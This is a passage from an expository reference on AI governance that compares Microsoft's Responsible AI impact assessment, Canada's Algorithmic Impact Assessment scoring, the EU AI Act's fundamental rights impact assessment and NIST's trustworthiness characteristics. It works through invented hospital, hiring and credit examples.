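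Microsoft acknowledges that closing a gap may appear to affect performance and that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs", and it tells teams to consult their attorney. If a difference remains, the team documents any "justifiable factors" behind it and publishes the difference for customers. F2 doesn't define a justifiable factor. A team could truthfully write that low-income patients tend to leave the hospital earlier, even though that tendency is the cause of the harm.

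### HEROS under STRIDE

The guide doesn't include a threat model of HEROS, so the table below is this reference's own exercise using STRIDE, a security checklist of six threat categories. The exercise assumes that HEROS runs on a supplier's servers and receives patient records from the hospital, and that nurses can view the shift schedule but only administrators can change it.

| Threat | Example for HEROS |
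|---|---|
| Spoofing | A nurse logs in with an administrator's password and changes the shifts |
| Tampering | A nurse edits the schedule directly in the database |
| Repudiation | Someone gives a friend's relative a longer stay and denies it, and the system kept no log |
| Information disclosure | An outsider uses the model's predictions to work out that a particular person had surgery at the hospital |
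| Denial of service | An attacker shuts the system down during an emergency |
| Elevation of privilege | A nurse exploits a bug to gain an administrator's powers |

The staff member who hacks the schedule appears in three rows, one for each route. This is more useful than the single line in the impact assessment because each route needs a different fix. A second login step would make a stolen password less useful, but it wouldn't stop someone who can write to the database.

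The low-income patients don't appear in any row. The hospital's records are genuine, and nobody has altered them. The staff who see the predictions have permission to see them, and the system is running normally. Even if the supplier fixed all six threats, the error rate for low-income patients in the invented example would still be 25%.

The insurer's case is less clear-cut. If the insurer obtained the predictions without permission, an analyst would list this under information disclosure. But if the hospital shares expected stays with insurers so that they can approve payment, the insurer is an authorized recipient, and STRIDE has no prompt about how an authorized recipient might use the information against a patient. An analyst who knows hospitals well might still think of this.

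The HEROS team left past patients off its list of stakeholders because their data was anonymous. However, the exercise's information disclosure row describes membership inference, which can work even on records without names. Whether it would work on HEROS depends on the model, but the possibility is a good reason to put past patients back on the list.

A team that followed only the guide would get little help with any of this. Microsoft does suggest thinking "from a hacker's perspective" in the section on adverse impacts. The guide gives questions and examples for other principles, but under "Privacy and Security" it only refers teams to the company's privacy standard and security policy. Its prompts for mitigating harms omit privacy and security. The Standard's security Goal is one sentence requiring AI systems to be secure in accordance with the security policy.

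Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a page for customers, explains that the privacy, security and accessibility Goals defer to existing programs. It counts 14 Goals in the Standard instead of 17, which matches the total without those three. Threat modeling happens separately, as part of the Security Development Lifecycle. This avoids writing the same security rules twice, but the HEROS team could finish its impact assessment without learning that its reasoning about past patients was wrong.

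### Changes since 2022

HEROS would still count as Sensitive Use. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) uses a system that prioritizes access to healthcare as its example for the first trigger. The company received more Sensitive Use cases from health and life sciences in 2024 than from any other field.

One of the health cases was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The review identified the risk that a draft would not match the radiologist's findings. Microsoft left the feature off by default and required the radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the drafts were accurate or busy radiologists were approving them too readily.

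Microsoft also added requirements for generative AI in 2023. In 2024 it launched an internal tool that puts the Standard's requirements into one workflow, and teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert advice that year. The company created new Restricted Uses to match practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft still relied on impact assessments to help teams think through unsupported uses.

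Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes larger changes. The company has rebuilt the Standard, with one chapter for AI that it develops and another for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform and application, and additional requirements apply in particular scenarios, such as AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The deployment chapter prohibits Restricted Uses.

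The number of reviews has also grown, and between July 2025 and June 2026 Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Uses. An employee with a new generative AI product now answers a few factual questions, and an automated process assigns the relevant requirements. This would probably work for the first step with HEROS, because whether a system affects access to healthcare is a factual question. A short questionnaire seems less likely to identify the patients who went home early, since the HEROS team found them through open-ended discussion.

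It isn't clear how much of that discussion remains. In its 2025 report, Microsoft listed threat modeling and responsible AI impact assessments among its ways of finding risks. The 2026 list includes threat modeling, red teaming, customer feedback, incident response and external research, but not impact assessments. That list may not be complete, and Microsoft still requires risk assessments under the new Standard, so the omission doesn't prove that the company has dropped impact assessments.

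The reviews still find harms that involve no attacker. Copilot Health, which answers users' medical questions, went through a Sensitive Use review before its release to some American users in May 2026. The team worried that people would leave out important details. For example, someone with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight and could get an answer that was correct but unsafe for them. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

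The Standard now covers security more fully than it did in 2022. Microsoft has developed threat modeling techniques for AI agents and added them to the Standard and the Security Development Lifecycle. More than 3,000 engineers have attended workshops on them. The techniques cover risks such as an agent misusing its tools, gaining permissions it shouldn't have, or acting on false memories planted by an attacker. They would be valuable if HEROS were an agent, but they don't address biased hospital records.

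Microsoft's security response center also records harm alongside security threats. In 2025 it escalated more than 600 reports to full AI safety or security cases. Of these cases, 37.5% fall into the six STRIDE categories and another 13% into a separate category, "AI-derived harm". That category resembles the seventh STRIDE letter half-seriously proposed in the textbook.

Such figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how common each kind of harm is. Microsoft found that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use and none resulted from malfunction or ordinary use. But the company learns of incidents mainly through automated detection, security researchers and its own employees. A patient who lost a bed because of HEROS probably could not report it, just like the applicants whom the hiring filter rejected.

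## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Before a Canadian federal department can use software to make or support decisions about people, it has to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The government turns the answers into a score that determines the safeguards the system needs, whereas Microsoft's teams describe harms in words and rate them by judgment.

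### Origins in environmental review

Impact assessment is older than AI. A company that wants to build a dam first studies how it would affect the river, and an agency that wants to collect personal data does a privacy impact assessment. In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, proposed a similar assessment for algorithms used by public agencies.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out the institute's process. An agency would review a system before acquiring it and disclose it to the public. There would be one period for public comment and another for due process challenges, and the agency would have to renew the assessment later. Reisman and colleagues compared this to an environmental impact assessment. They wanted agencies to work out whether and where algorithms were acceptable.

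Canadian officials were already planning their own version. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 workshop paper, cited public distrust as one reason for it. In an Ipsos poll that May, only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI to implement policies such as those on who can immigrate, and 30% accepted algorithms deciding who gets support such as employment insurance.

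The government launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on March 4, 2019 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians*, 2019). The Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments and maintains the questionnaire. Its Directive is weaker than AI Now's proposal in one respect, because the 2023 text gives the public no period to comment on a system or challenge it before launch, although people can challenge a decision afterwards.

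### Which systems need an assessment

The Directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives résumé screening as an example. The Directive applies even if an official makes the final decision, and even if the system follows human-written rules and involves no AI. It doesn't apply to spam filters or to chatbots that only direct people to government websites.

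About 97 federal institutions have to comply with the Directive. The Canada Revenue Agency, which deals with nearly every adult in the country, is exempt because of the law that created it. The Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems are also exempt, although the government encourages departments to apply as much of the Directive to national security systems as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 need an assessment only after a significant change.

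The 2023 text also excluded seven Agents of Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed ending that exclusion.

### How answers become a score

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The risk questions fall into six areas, and the points from all six add up to the raw score.

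The last column of the table shows invented scores for the hiring filter from the Harms Modeling example, assuming a federal department adopted it.

| Area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points | Hiring filter (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, and whom the program serves | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | What it can do, who built it and who is accountable | 9 | 17 | 8 |
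| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain its output, and whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as hiring or social assistance | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | Personal information, sources and bias | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. Level I (little to no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) up to 100%.

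The data area carries more points than the impact area. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36% of the total, which by itself is only Level II. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly pick up points elsewhere. But a good part of the score depends on how the department gets its data and builds its software rather than on harm.

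### Moving the hiring filter down a level

The hiring filter's raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, so it starts at Level III. The department can lower the score through mitigation, which is worth up to 77 points. Of these, 10 are for consulting people and 67 are for measures such as bias testing, audit trails and privacy protection.

Mitigation counts only if there is enough of it. A department with at least 80% of the points, which in practice means 62, gets 15% off its raw score. If the hiring filter's department has 62 points, the calculation is:

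current score = 90 − (0.15 × 90) = 76.5

76.5 / 169 = 45%

The filter is now at Level II. With 61 points, the department would get no deduction, and the filter would stay at Level III.

The deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is near the bottom of that level's range. A Level III system drops to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59%, because 85% of any higher score is still more than 50%.

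The department completes the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. The first time, many of the mitigation questions are about plans, such as whether the department will test the model for bias. The second time, they are about what it has done, and the department publishes this second version. If it said it would test for bias but didn't, it could lose the points that moved the filter to Level II.

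### What each level requires

The table below summarizes the main differences between levels in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government published an update to the directive in June 2025, according to slides on the website of NAPPO, a North American plant protection body. Under the current rules, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

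| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice plus published documentation | Notice plus published documentation |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
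| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments must also explain their decisions. At Level I, they only need to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, they must give anyone they refuse a benefit or service an explanation of that person's case.

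For the hiring filter, the most important difference between Levels II and III is probably human involvement. At Level III, a person has to make the final decision about each applicant, while at Level II the filter could reject applicants by itself. A department can earn the right to remove the human by doing well on other safeguards. That seems odd, though the recruiter may not be much of a safeguard here, since no single ranking reveals the bias. A bias test might protect more women than a recruiter would, if the department acts on the results.

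### Security on the questionnaire

Only a handful of the 106 questions concern security. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments state whether the system is at heightened risk from malicious actors, such as fraudsters, what the data's security classification is, and whether they have a process for granting and revoking access. Two more questions, about designing security in from the start and keeping the system off all networks, are listed under privacy.

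The question about malicious actors asks for a yes or no, with no follow-up. Suppose an applicant adds invisible keywords to a résumé so that the hiring filter ranks it higher. A department that had already thought of this trick could answer yes, but departments would need threat modeling to discover the trick or choose a defense, because the questionnaire doesn't help with either.

The Directive deals with this by requiring a separate security risk assessment during development, under the government's security policy. The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, from January 2026, also tells departments to consult their security, privacy, legal, data ethics and equity teams about which assessments a project needs. Microsoft's impact assessment similarly refers teams to the company's security policy. In the Canadian assessment, however, the question about malicious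 actors is one of the risk questions, so a security concern can help raise a system's impact level.

Keeping the security questions short makes sense because departments publish the answers, and a detailed list of the filter's weaknesses would help applicants trying to fool it. The government's scope guide says the tool was designed to avoid releasing sensitive information.

### What departments publish

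The Government of Canada's Open Government Portal has assessments from several departments, including one for tools that help process privately sponsored refugee applications, one on Veterans Affairs disability benefits, and one for the border agency's Remote Reporting program. Departments post them as readable documents and as data files, so a researcher could compare answers across systems.

One published assessment covers a machine-learning model for managing the workload of employment insurance claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model use an older version of the questionnaire. The raw score is 30, and the mitigation score of 29 was too low for a deduction from it. The model is at Level I, so the department didn't need a peer review or a public notice.

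The document says that the department gives priority to active claims and that officers recalculate a client's file if the client asks about it. A separate branch reviews contentious issues that claimants haven't declared. A threat model would not contain these details, which help a reader see who might lose out. A person whose claim is no longer active may wait longer unless they ask. Because Level I requires no notice, that person may not know that a model is involved or that asking could help, so the safeguard works best for people who already suspect a problem.

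### Checking compliance

Outsiders can't easily notice that a system's assessment is missing unless they know the system exists. The government's AI Register, a public list of where federal institutions use AI, should make such gaps easier to spot. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) presents the register as a way to provide transparency.

According to the OECD, officials compiled the register's first version from published assessments and other sources, including access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. The assessments alone evidently didn't cover all of the government's AI. Departments may still have followed the rules, since the Directive doesn't apply to AI that plays no part in administrative decisions. A fair count of missing assessments would include only register entries that fall within the Directive's scope.

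In its 2024 review, the Secretariat set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and that departments submit a summary before launch, explaining how the system meets the Directive's requirements. It also proposed publishing an overview every year. These proposals suggest that the Secretariat had no routine way of checking compliance before then. Departments now have to approve their assessments when they review them, so at least the approval proposal has taken effect.

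Enforcement is a weaker point. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to a violation with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. In *Directive*, a legal article that uses the Canadian rules as its example, Mabkhout observes that government directives are not truly legally binding. A rejected applicant would therefore probably struggle to win a court case just by showing that a department had skipped its assessment.

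### Departments assess themselves

The department that wants a system fills in the questionnaire itself and has an interest in a low score, though it also knows the program best. AI Now's proposal also had agencies assess themselves, but combined this with public comment and access for outside researchers.

Peer review is Canada's main check on the department's answers. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers consider whether the answers are accurate, whether the documentation supports them, and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. A reviewer could find, for example, that a Level II system belongs at Level IV and needs a second expert. The reviewer may not be independent, because the department can hire a contractor for the job.

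The larger gap is at Level I, the bottom of the scale, because peer review starts at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A department that wrongly rates its system Level I therefore avoids the reviewer who could have caught the mistake. The only outside check left is publication, which depends on somebody reading the assessment. Spot-checking a few Level I assessments each year would close this gap cheaply.

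### A score can be gamed

A department can lower its score without lying outright. For several impact questions, it picks one of four ratings, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". These ratings are ordinal, like those on Microsoft's worksheet, and converting them to points has the same weakness. An official unsure whether the hiring filter's effect on equality is moderate or high has a reason to choose moderate.

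The Secretariat also instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it isn't cautious for risk questions, where a department that never looked into a risk can score lower than one that looked and found it.

The cutoff for mitigation also encourages departments to choose measures for their points. A department needs 62 points to get the full deduction, and the measures other than consultation are worth 67, so it could qualify without consulting anyone. A department with 61 points has a strong incentive to add another measure, whether or not it would help anyone.

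One advantage of the score is that two departments that give the same answers get the same level, which Microsoft's worksheet can't guarantee. Departments also have to explain their impact ratings in writing, so critics can quote the explanations when they challenge a rating. The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment has no score to game, but readers can't see at a glance which systems are the most serious. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials who run Canada's tool call it a work in progress. They could fix the rule about unknown answers by changing one sentence.

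### An impact on a form and a harm in life

The most fundamental criticism is that even a department that answers honestly is accountable only for the effects the form counts, and whoever writes the form decides what those are. This follows from the argument in Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), which draws on environmental, privacy and human rights assessments, that accountability and the definition of "impact" shape each other. The report's ten components of a good assessment therefore include public consultation and a means of redress. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) describes the Canadian version as a checklist, and this problem is probably worst in that format.

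The 2025 wording partly addresses the criticism. Departments describe which clients will suffer the most significant negative impacts, and how badly the system could affect someone by wrongly including or overlooking them. They also report harms that clients or the media have already raised about the existing service. If they didn't consult the people the system will hurt, they have to explain why.

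These questions could still miss the patients in Microsoft's hospital example, who went home early because they couldn't afford to stay. One question covers whether the system performs equally well for different groups, but its examples (gender, age, race, language, ethnicity and disability) don't include income. Another covers bias in the training data, but a team that saw only accurate records of short stays could sincerely answer that it had found none. The team could, however, include these patients in its answer to the open-ended question about who suffers most.

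## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act also requires some organizations to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they use an AI system. They consider how their use of the system could affect rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as non-discrimination, data protection and consumer protection. The assessment does not use a scored questionnaire like Canada's.

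### Which organizations have to do one

The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. Article 27 applies only to some deployers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the system's use must be on the Act's high-risk list. The deployer must also be a public body, a private company that provides public services, or an organization that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

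| Organization and its use of AI | Assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public university scores entrance exams | Yes | It is a public body, and the use is high-risk |
| A bank scores loan applicants | Yes | Credit scoring counts even at a private company |
| A retail chain ranks job applications | No | The use is high-risk, but the chain is private and provides no public service |
| A city's water company controls its pumps | No | Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure |
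| A software firm sells the bank its scoring model | No | It is a provider and has other duties |

The retail chain in the Harms Modeling example has a hiring filter that may rank women lower. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software for sorting résumés among the high-risk uses. The firm that built the filter would therefore have to manage its risks, but the chain could start using it without a rights assessment. A government department that bought the same filter would need one. This difference makes little sense from the point of view of a rejected applicant, who loses the interview in both cases.

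### When the duty starts

Deployers have to comply from December 2, 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the date from August 2, 2026. Some pages still give the original date, including *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), which the Spanish consumer federation CECU published before the change. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028, but Article 27 doesn't cover that category.

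The EU postponed the rules mainly because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a bank starts using a scoring model in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed, but banks have no such deadline. A bank that didn't change its model could therefore avoid the assessment indefinitely. Credit models need updating as the economy changes, but it isn't obvious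 which updates would count as a significant change in design.

### A bank's assessment

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software vendor. The model gives low scores to people with short credit histories. Some of them have recently moved to the country and repaid every debt they had abroad, but the model has no access to foreign records. The table shows what the bank might write for each of the six items in Article 27.

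| Required content | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The score decides which applications for personal loans the bank approves or rejects automatically, and which go to a loan officer |
| How long and how often | For every application, during a three-year contract |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, their families, and recent migrants in particular |
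| Specific risks of harm to them | Recent migrants lose loans that they could have repaid |
| Human oversight | A loan officer can overrule a low score |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The bank stops automatic rejections for short credit histories and reconsiders past ones; applicants can complain to a team with the power to reverse a decision |

The fourth item is the hardest. The records are accurate and nobody has attacked anything, as with the hospital patients who went home early, so the bank finds this harm only if someone there knows why a reliable borrower might have a short history.

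The bank must finish the assessment before it first uses the model, and update it if any of the six items changes. It must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, of the results, but it doesn't need the regulator's approval. Article 27 doesn't set a level of harm at which the bank has to abandon the model, and the last item covers what the bank will do after people have been harmed.

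The AI Office has drafted a template for the assessment, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from November 16, 2026, describes a questionnaire that follows the six items in order. An explanatory notice covers which deployers need an assessment, when they need it, and how their duties relate to the provider's. The public can comment until January 15, 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will be available.

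### Rating each right separately

Article 27 lists what an assessment must contain but gives no method for judging how serious a risk is. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote one such method for the Commission's research department. His note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), is for researchers applying for EU funding and the experts who review the ethics of their projects. It "does not constitute official EU guidance", but Mantelero designed the method to be consistent with the AI Act.

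The assessor identifies the rights that a system could affect and rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each as low, medium, high or very high. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor bases each rating on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how grave it is, and how hard it would be to undo. The assessor doesn't convert the levels into numbers or average them across rights.

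A hypothetical choice between two models shows the problem with averaging. Model A is the one that turns away recent migrants and is otherwise harmless. Model B has several lesser faults, such as using more personal data than it needs and giving vague reasons for rejections. Suppose the bank ignores Mantelero's advice and scores the levels from 1 to 4.

| Right | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
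| Non-discrimination | Very high (4) | Medium (2) |
| Protection of personal data | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Private life | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Consumer protection | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Effective remedy | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Average | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Model A looks safer, although it is the only one with a very high risk to anybody's rights. Averaging would let the bank make it look safer still by padding the list with five more rights that the model barely affects, each rated low. The average would fall to 1.3, but the recent migrants would be no better off.

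Another reason not to average the ratings is legal. Each right protects a person separately, so a bank's careful handling of everyone's data doesn't compensate someone who is denied a loan because of discrimination. If each right has its own rating, the bank has to explain the "very high" and can't hide it in an average with four low ratings.

Mantelero's method still requires some judgment, because the assessor has to combine several ratings within each right. The number of people affected is especially hard to rate. If recent migrants make up 3% of the bank's applicants, a harm to them affects a small share of all applicants but may affect most of those migrants. A bank that measures the harm against all applicants could give a grave harm a lower rating because its victims are a minority. Rating the harm for each affected group would be better, and it also suits Article 27, which requires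 deployers to name the groups and the risks to them.

### The Catalan authority's tool

Mantelero also led the working group behind a model from Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT. The authority presented the model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025 after trying it on four real cases, though it later gave the number as five. It has since turned the model into free desktop software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes the software in detail.

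The user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect, and rates four indicators for each right: probability, exposure (how many people the harm could reach), gravity, and the effort needed to overcome the harm. The user then enters mitigation measures, and the program recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report.

The two methods share an author and have much in common. The main practical difference is that the software takes the user through the steps and has them rate the risk both before and after mitigation. For the credit model, the bank might promise that a loan officer will review every short credit history, and then lower its rating of the probability of wrongful rejection from high to low. Whether the lower rating is reasonable depends on how often loan officers overrule the score. The program can't check this, and APDCAT warns that the results depend on what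 the organization enters.

The software runs on the user's own computer and makes no remote connections, which helps if the bank's description of its model is confidential. A bank could use it to think through the risks but would still have to submit the Commission's official form.

### Four assessments of one model

The bank's rights assessment is one of at least four assessments that EU law can require for the same credit model, and two organizations carry them out.

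| Assessment | Who does it | What it might cover for the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, Article 9 of the AI Act | Vendor | Whether the score is less accurate for some groups |
| Cybersecurity, Article 15 of the AI Act | Vendor | Whether someone could poison the training data |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 of the AI Act | Bank | Which of its applicants could lose out, and how they can complain |
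| Data protection impact assessment, Article 35 of the EU's data protection law | Bank | Whether it needs all the personal data it collects |

Risk management under Article 9 is closer to harms modeling than to threat modeling. The Act's definition of risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, combines the probability of harm with its severity, without reference to an attacker. The vendor must maintain the process throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and thresholds that the vendor has set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

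Threat modeling belongs under Article 15, which covers attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. A vendor can satisfy the article's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, so its security team could do this work with little reference to borrowers. But Article 8, which EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires providers to take their risk management into account when they meet the other requirements, including cybersecurity. A vendor that follows Article 8 would tell its security team which errors hurt borrowers most.

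The bank has no equivalent link, because none of the six items in Article 27 mentions security. The bank could list as a risk of harm that a fraudster might break into its connection with the vendor and lower other applicants' scores, but it would have to do so without a specific prompt on the form.

The data protection impact assessments that banks have done for years already cover, in principle, risks to all of a person's rights. But Mantelero argues that organizations using them tend to justify their decisions in terms of data protection and give other rights little attention. A data protection officer might correctly conclude that the bank collects credit histories lawfully and stores them securely, while the recent migrants would still be without loans.

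The 2026 amendments let a deployer refer to its data protection assessment, or copy relevant parts of it, in its fundamental rights impact assessment. This is sensible for the description of the system but riskier for the list of harms, because a bank could copy a section about data leaks and consider no other harms. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a network of Catalan data protection officers, combines both assessments in one document but addresses separately whether each is needed.

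### What falls between the provider and the deployer

Some harms depend on facts that the vendor and the bank each know only partly. The vendor knows how it trained the model but not which score the bank will require for a loan. With a cutoff of 500, the bank might reject 5% of the recent migrants who would have repaid, and with 600 it might reject 30% (both figures are invented). The vendor can't test a cutoff the bank hasn't chosen, and the bank may never think to test how the cutoff affects recent migrants.

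Article 27 partly addresses this by having the bank consider the vendor's information. But it also lets deployers rely on a provider's existing impact assessment "in similar cases" and doesn't define how similar the cases must be. A vendor could give every customer the same assessment, and a bank with many migrant customers could submit much the same text as a bank with almost none.

A local test for bias would be a better check. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. They must also meet strict conditions, such as deleting the data afterwards. This removes an obstacle, because a bank can't easily compare groups that it isn't allowed to record. But the article that allows this doesn't oblige anyone to run the test.

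The bank may also lack the model access it needs for a thorough test. If a company changes a system so much that the company becomes its provider, the original provider normally has to share technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. An ordinary deployer has no right to these under that rule and relies mainly on the instructions for use.

Another gap appears when several banks buy the same model. An applicant who gets a low score at one bank will get the same score at the others, but each bank might rate the harm as moderate because it assumes a rejected applicant can go elsewhere. Only the vendor knows how many banks it supplies, and it doesn't have to do a rights assessment.

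Finally, Article 27 doesn't cover some systems because they don't count as high-risk. The Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud from its rules on credit scoring, even though a false alarm could lock an innocent customer out of an account. Providers can also conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. They have to document this conclusion and register the system, but the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, including the deployer's impact assessment, then no longer apply. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, so the credit model would still count as high-risk. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights warned in a report on high-risk AI, FRA (2025), that the classification rules could create loopholes without further guidance.

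### Critics and defenders

CECU objects to Article 27's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Consultation is the clearest example. According to *Unlocking Ethical AI*, a commentary by the law firm Timelex, the EU encourages public-sector deployers to consult affected people, independent experts and civil society groups, but doesn't require it. Our imaginary bank could complete all six items without speaking to any migrants. Article 27 also doesn't require the bank to publish its assessment, so a rejected applicant might never find out that the bank had foreseen the problem.

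ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, made ten recommendations for closing such gaps. It wants assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights, or get help from someone who does, and to engage with affected people throughout. It also asks them to consider harms to groups and society, which might catch the case of many banks using the same model. Its most important recommendation may be that assessments should mainly aim to prevent violations, since a deployer could read the last of the six items as a plan for dealing with violations afterwards.

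More requirements would also mean longer forms, and the people who tested the Catalan model concluded from their cases that assessors could avoid long checklists. Adding requirements conflicts with that conclusion less than it seems to, because the bank would probably learn more from one conversation with a group that advises migrants than from fifty extra questions. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the nonprofit law center ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the duty a "watershed moment" but warns that reducing it to a checklist would be dangerous.

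*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, defends Article 27 by arguing that it sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers. The EU has fully harmonized the rules for providers so that they can sell the same system in every member state. A public authority, however, may assess a system more thoroughly than the Act requires, or decide not to use it, and the provider can't challenge that decision under EU market rules.

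If this is right, it is partly an advantage that Article 27 requires so little, because a government can require its own agencies to consult the public or publish their assessments without waiting for the EU to act. But the argument is about public authorities and gives no reason for a bank to do more than the minimum, since a bank earns interest on its loans whether or not it has considered the effects on the applicants it rejected.

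## The trustworthiness characteristics in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The main American framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and standards, released it in January 2023 after three workshops and two drafts for public comment. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system and describes the work an organization should do to achieve them. Security is one of the seven, and the other six cover much of what a threat model leaves out.

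NIST's framework covers harm to people, organizations and ecosystems. A person might lose a job opportunity, a group might suffer discrimination, and an organization might lose money or damage its reputation. Ecosystems include the global financial system, supply chains and the natural environment. Neither Microsoft's ten types of harm nor the EU's six items includes damage to a company's own reputation. NIST doesn't rank the three categories, so a company could follow the framework and still put its reputation ahead of the people its system harms.

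Each organization also decides how much risk to accept. The one limit NIST sets is that development and deployment should stop if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent, or the risk is catastrophic. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act has no such limit, but unlike NIST's framework, it is legally binding.

### Seven characteristics of one system

Suppose a health service uses an app that scores moles from photographs, and a nurse uses the score to decide whether to refer the patient to a skin specialist.

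**Valid and reliable.** A system is valid if evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST treats this characteristic as the base for the others.

Under defined conditions, a **safe** system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. An app that often can't read patients' photographs may still be safe if it sends all of those patients to a specialist.

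**Secure and resilient.** A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorized access and use. A resilient one withstands unexpected events or changes, or at least degrades gracefully.

A system is **accountable and transparent** when people who deal with it can get information about it and its output, and someone answers for the results. NIST pairs the two because people can't hold an organization to account for a decision they can't find out about.

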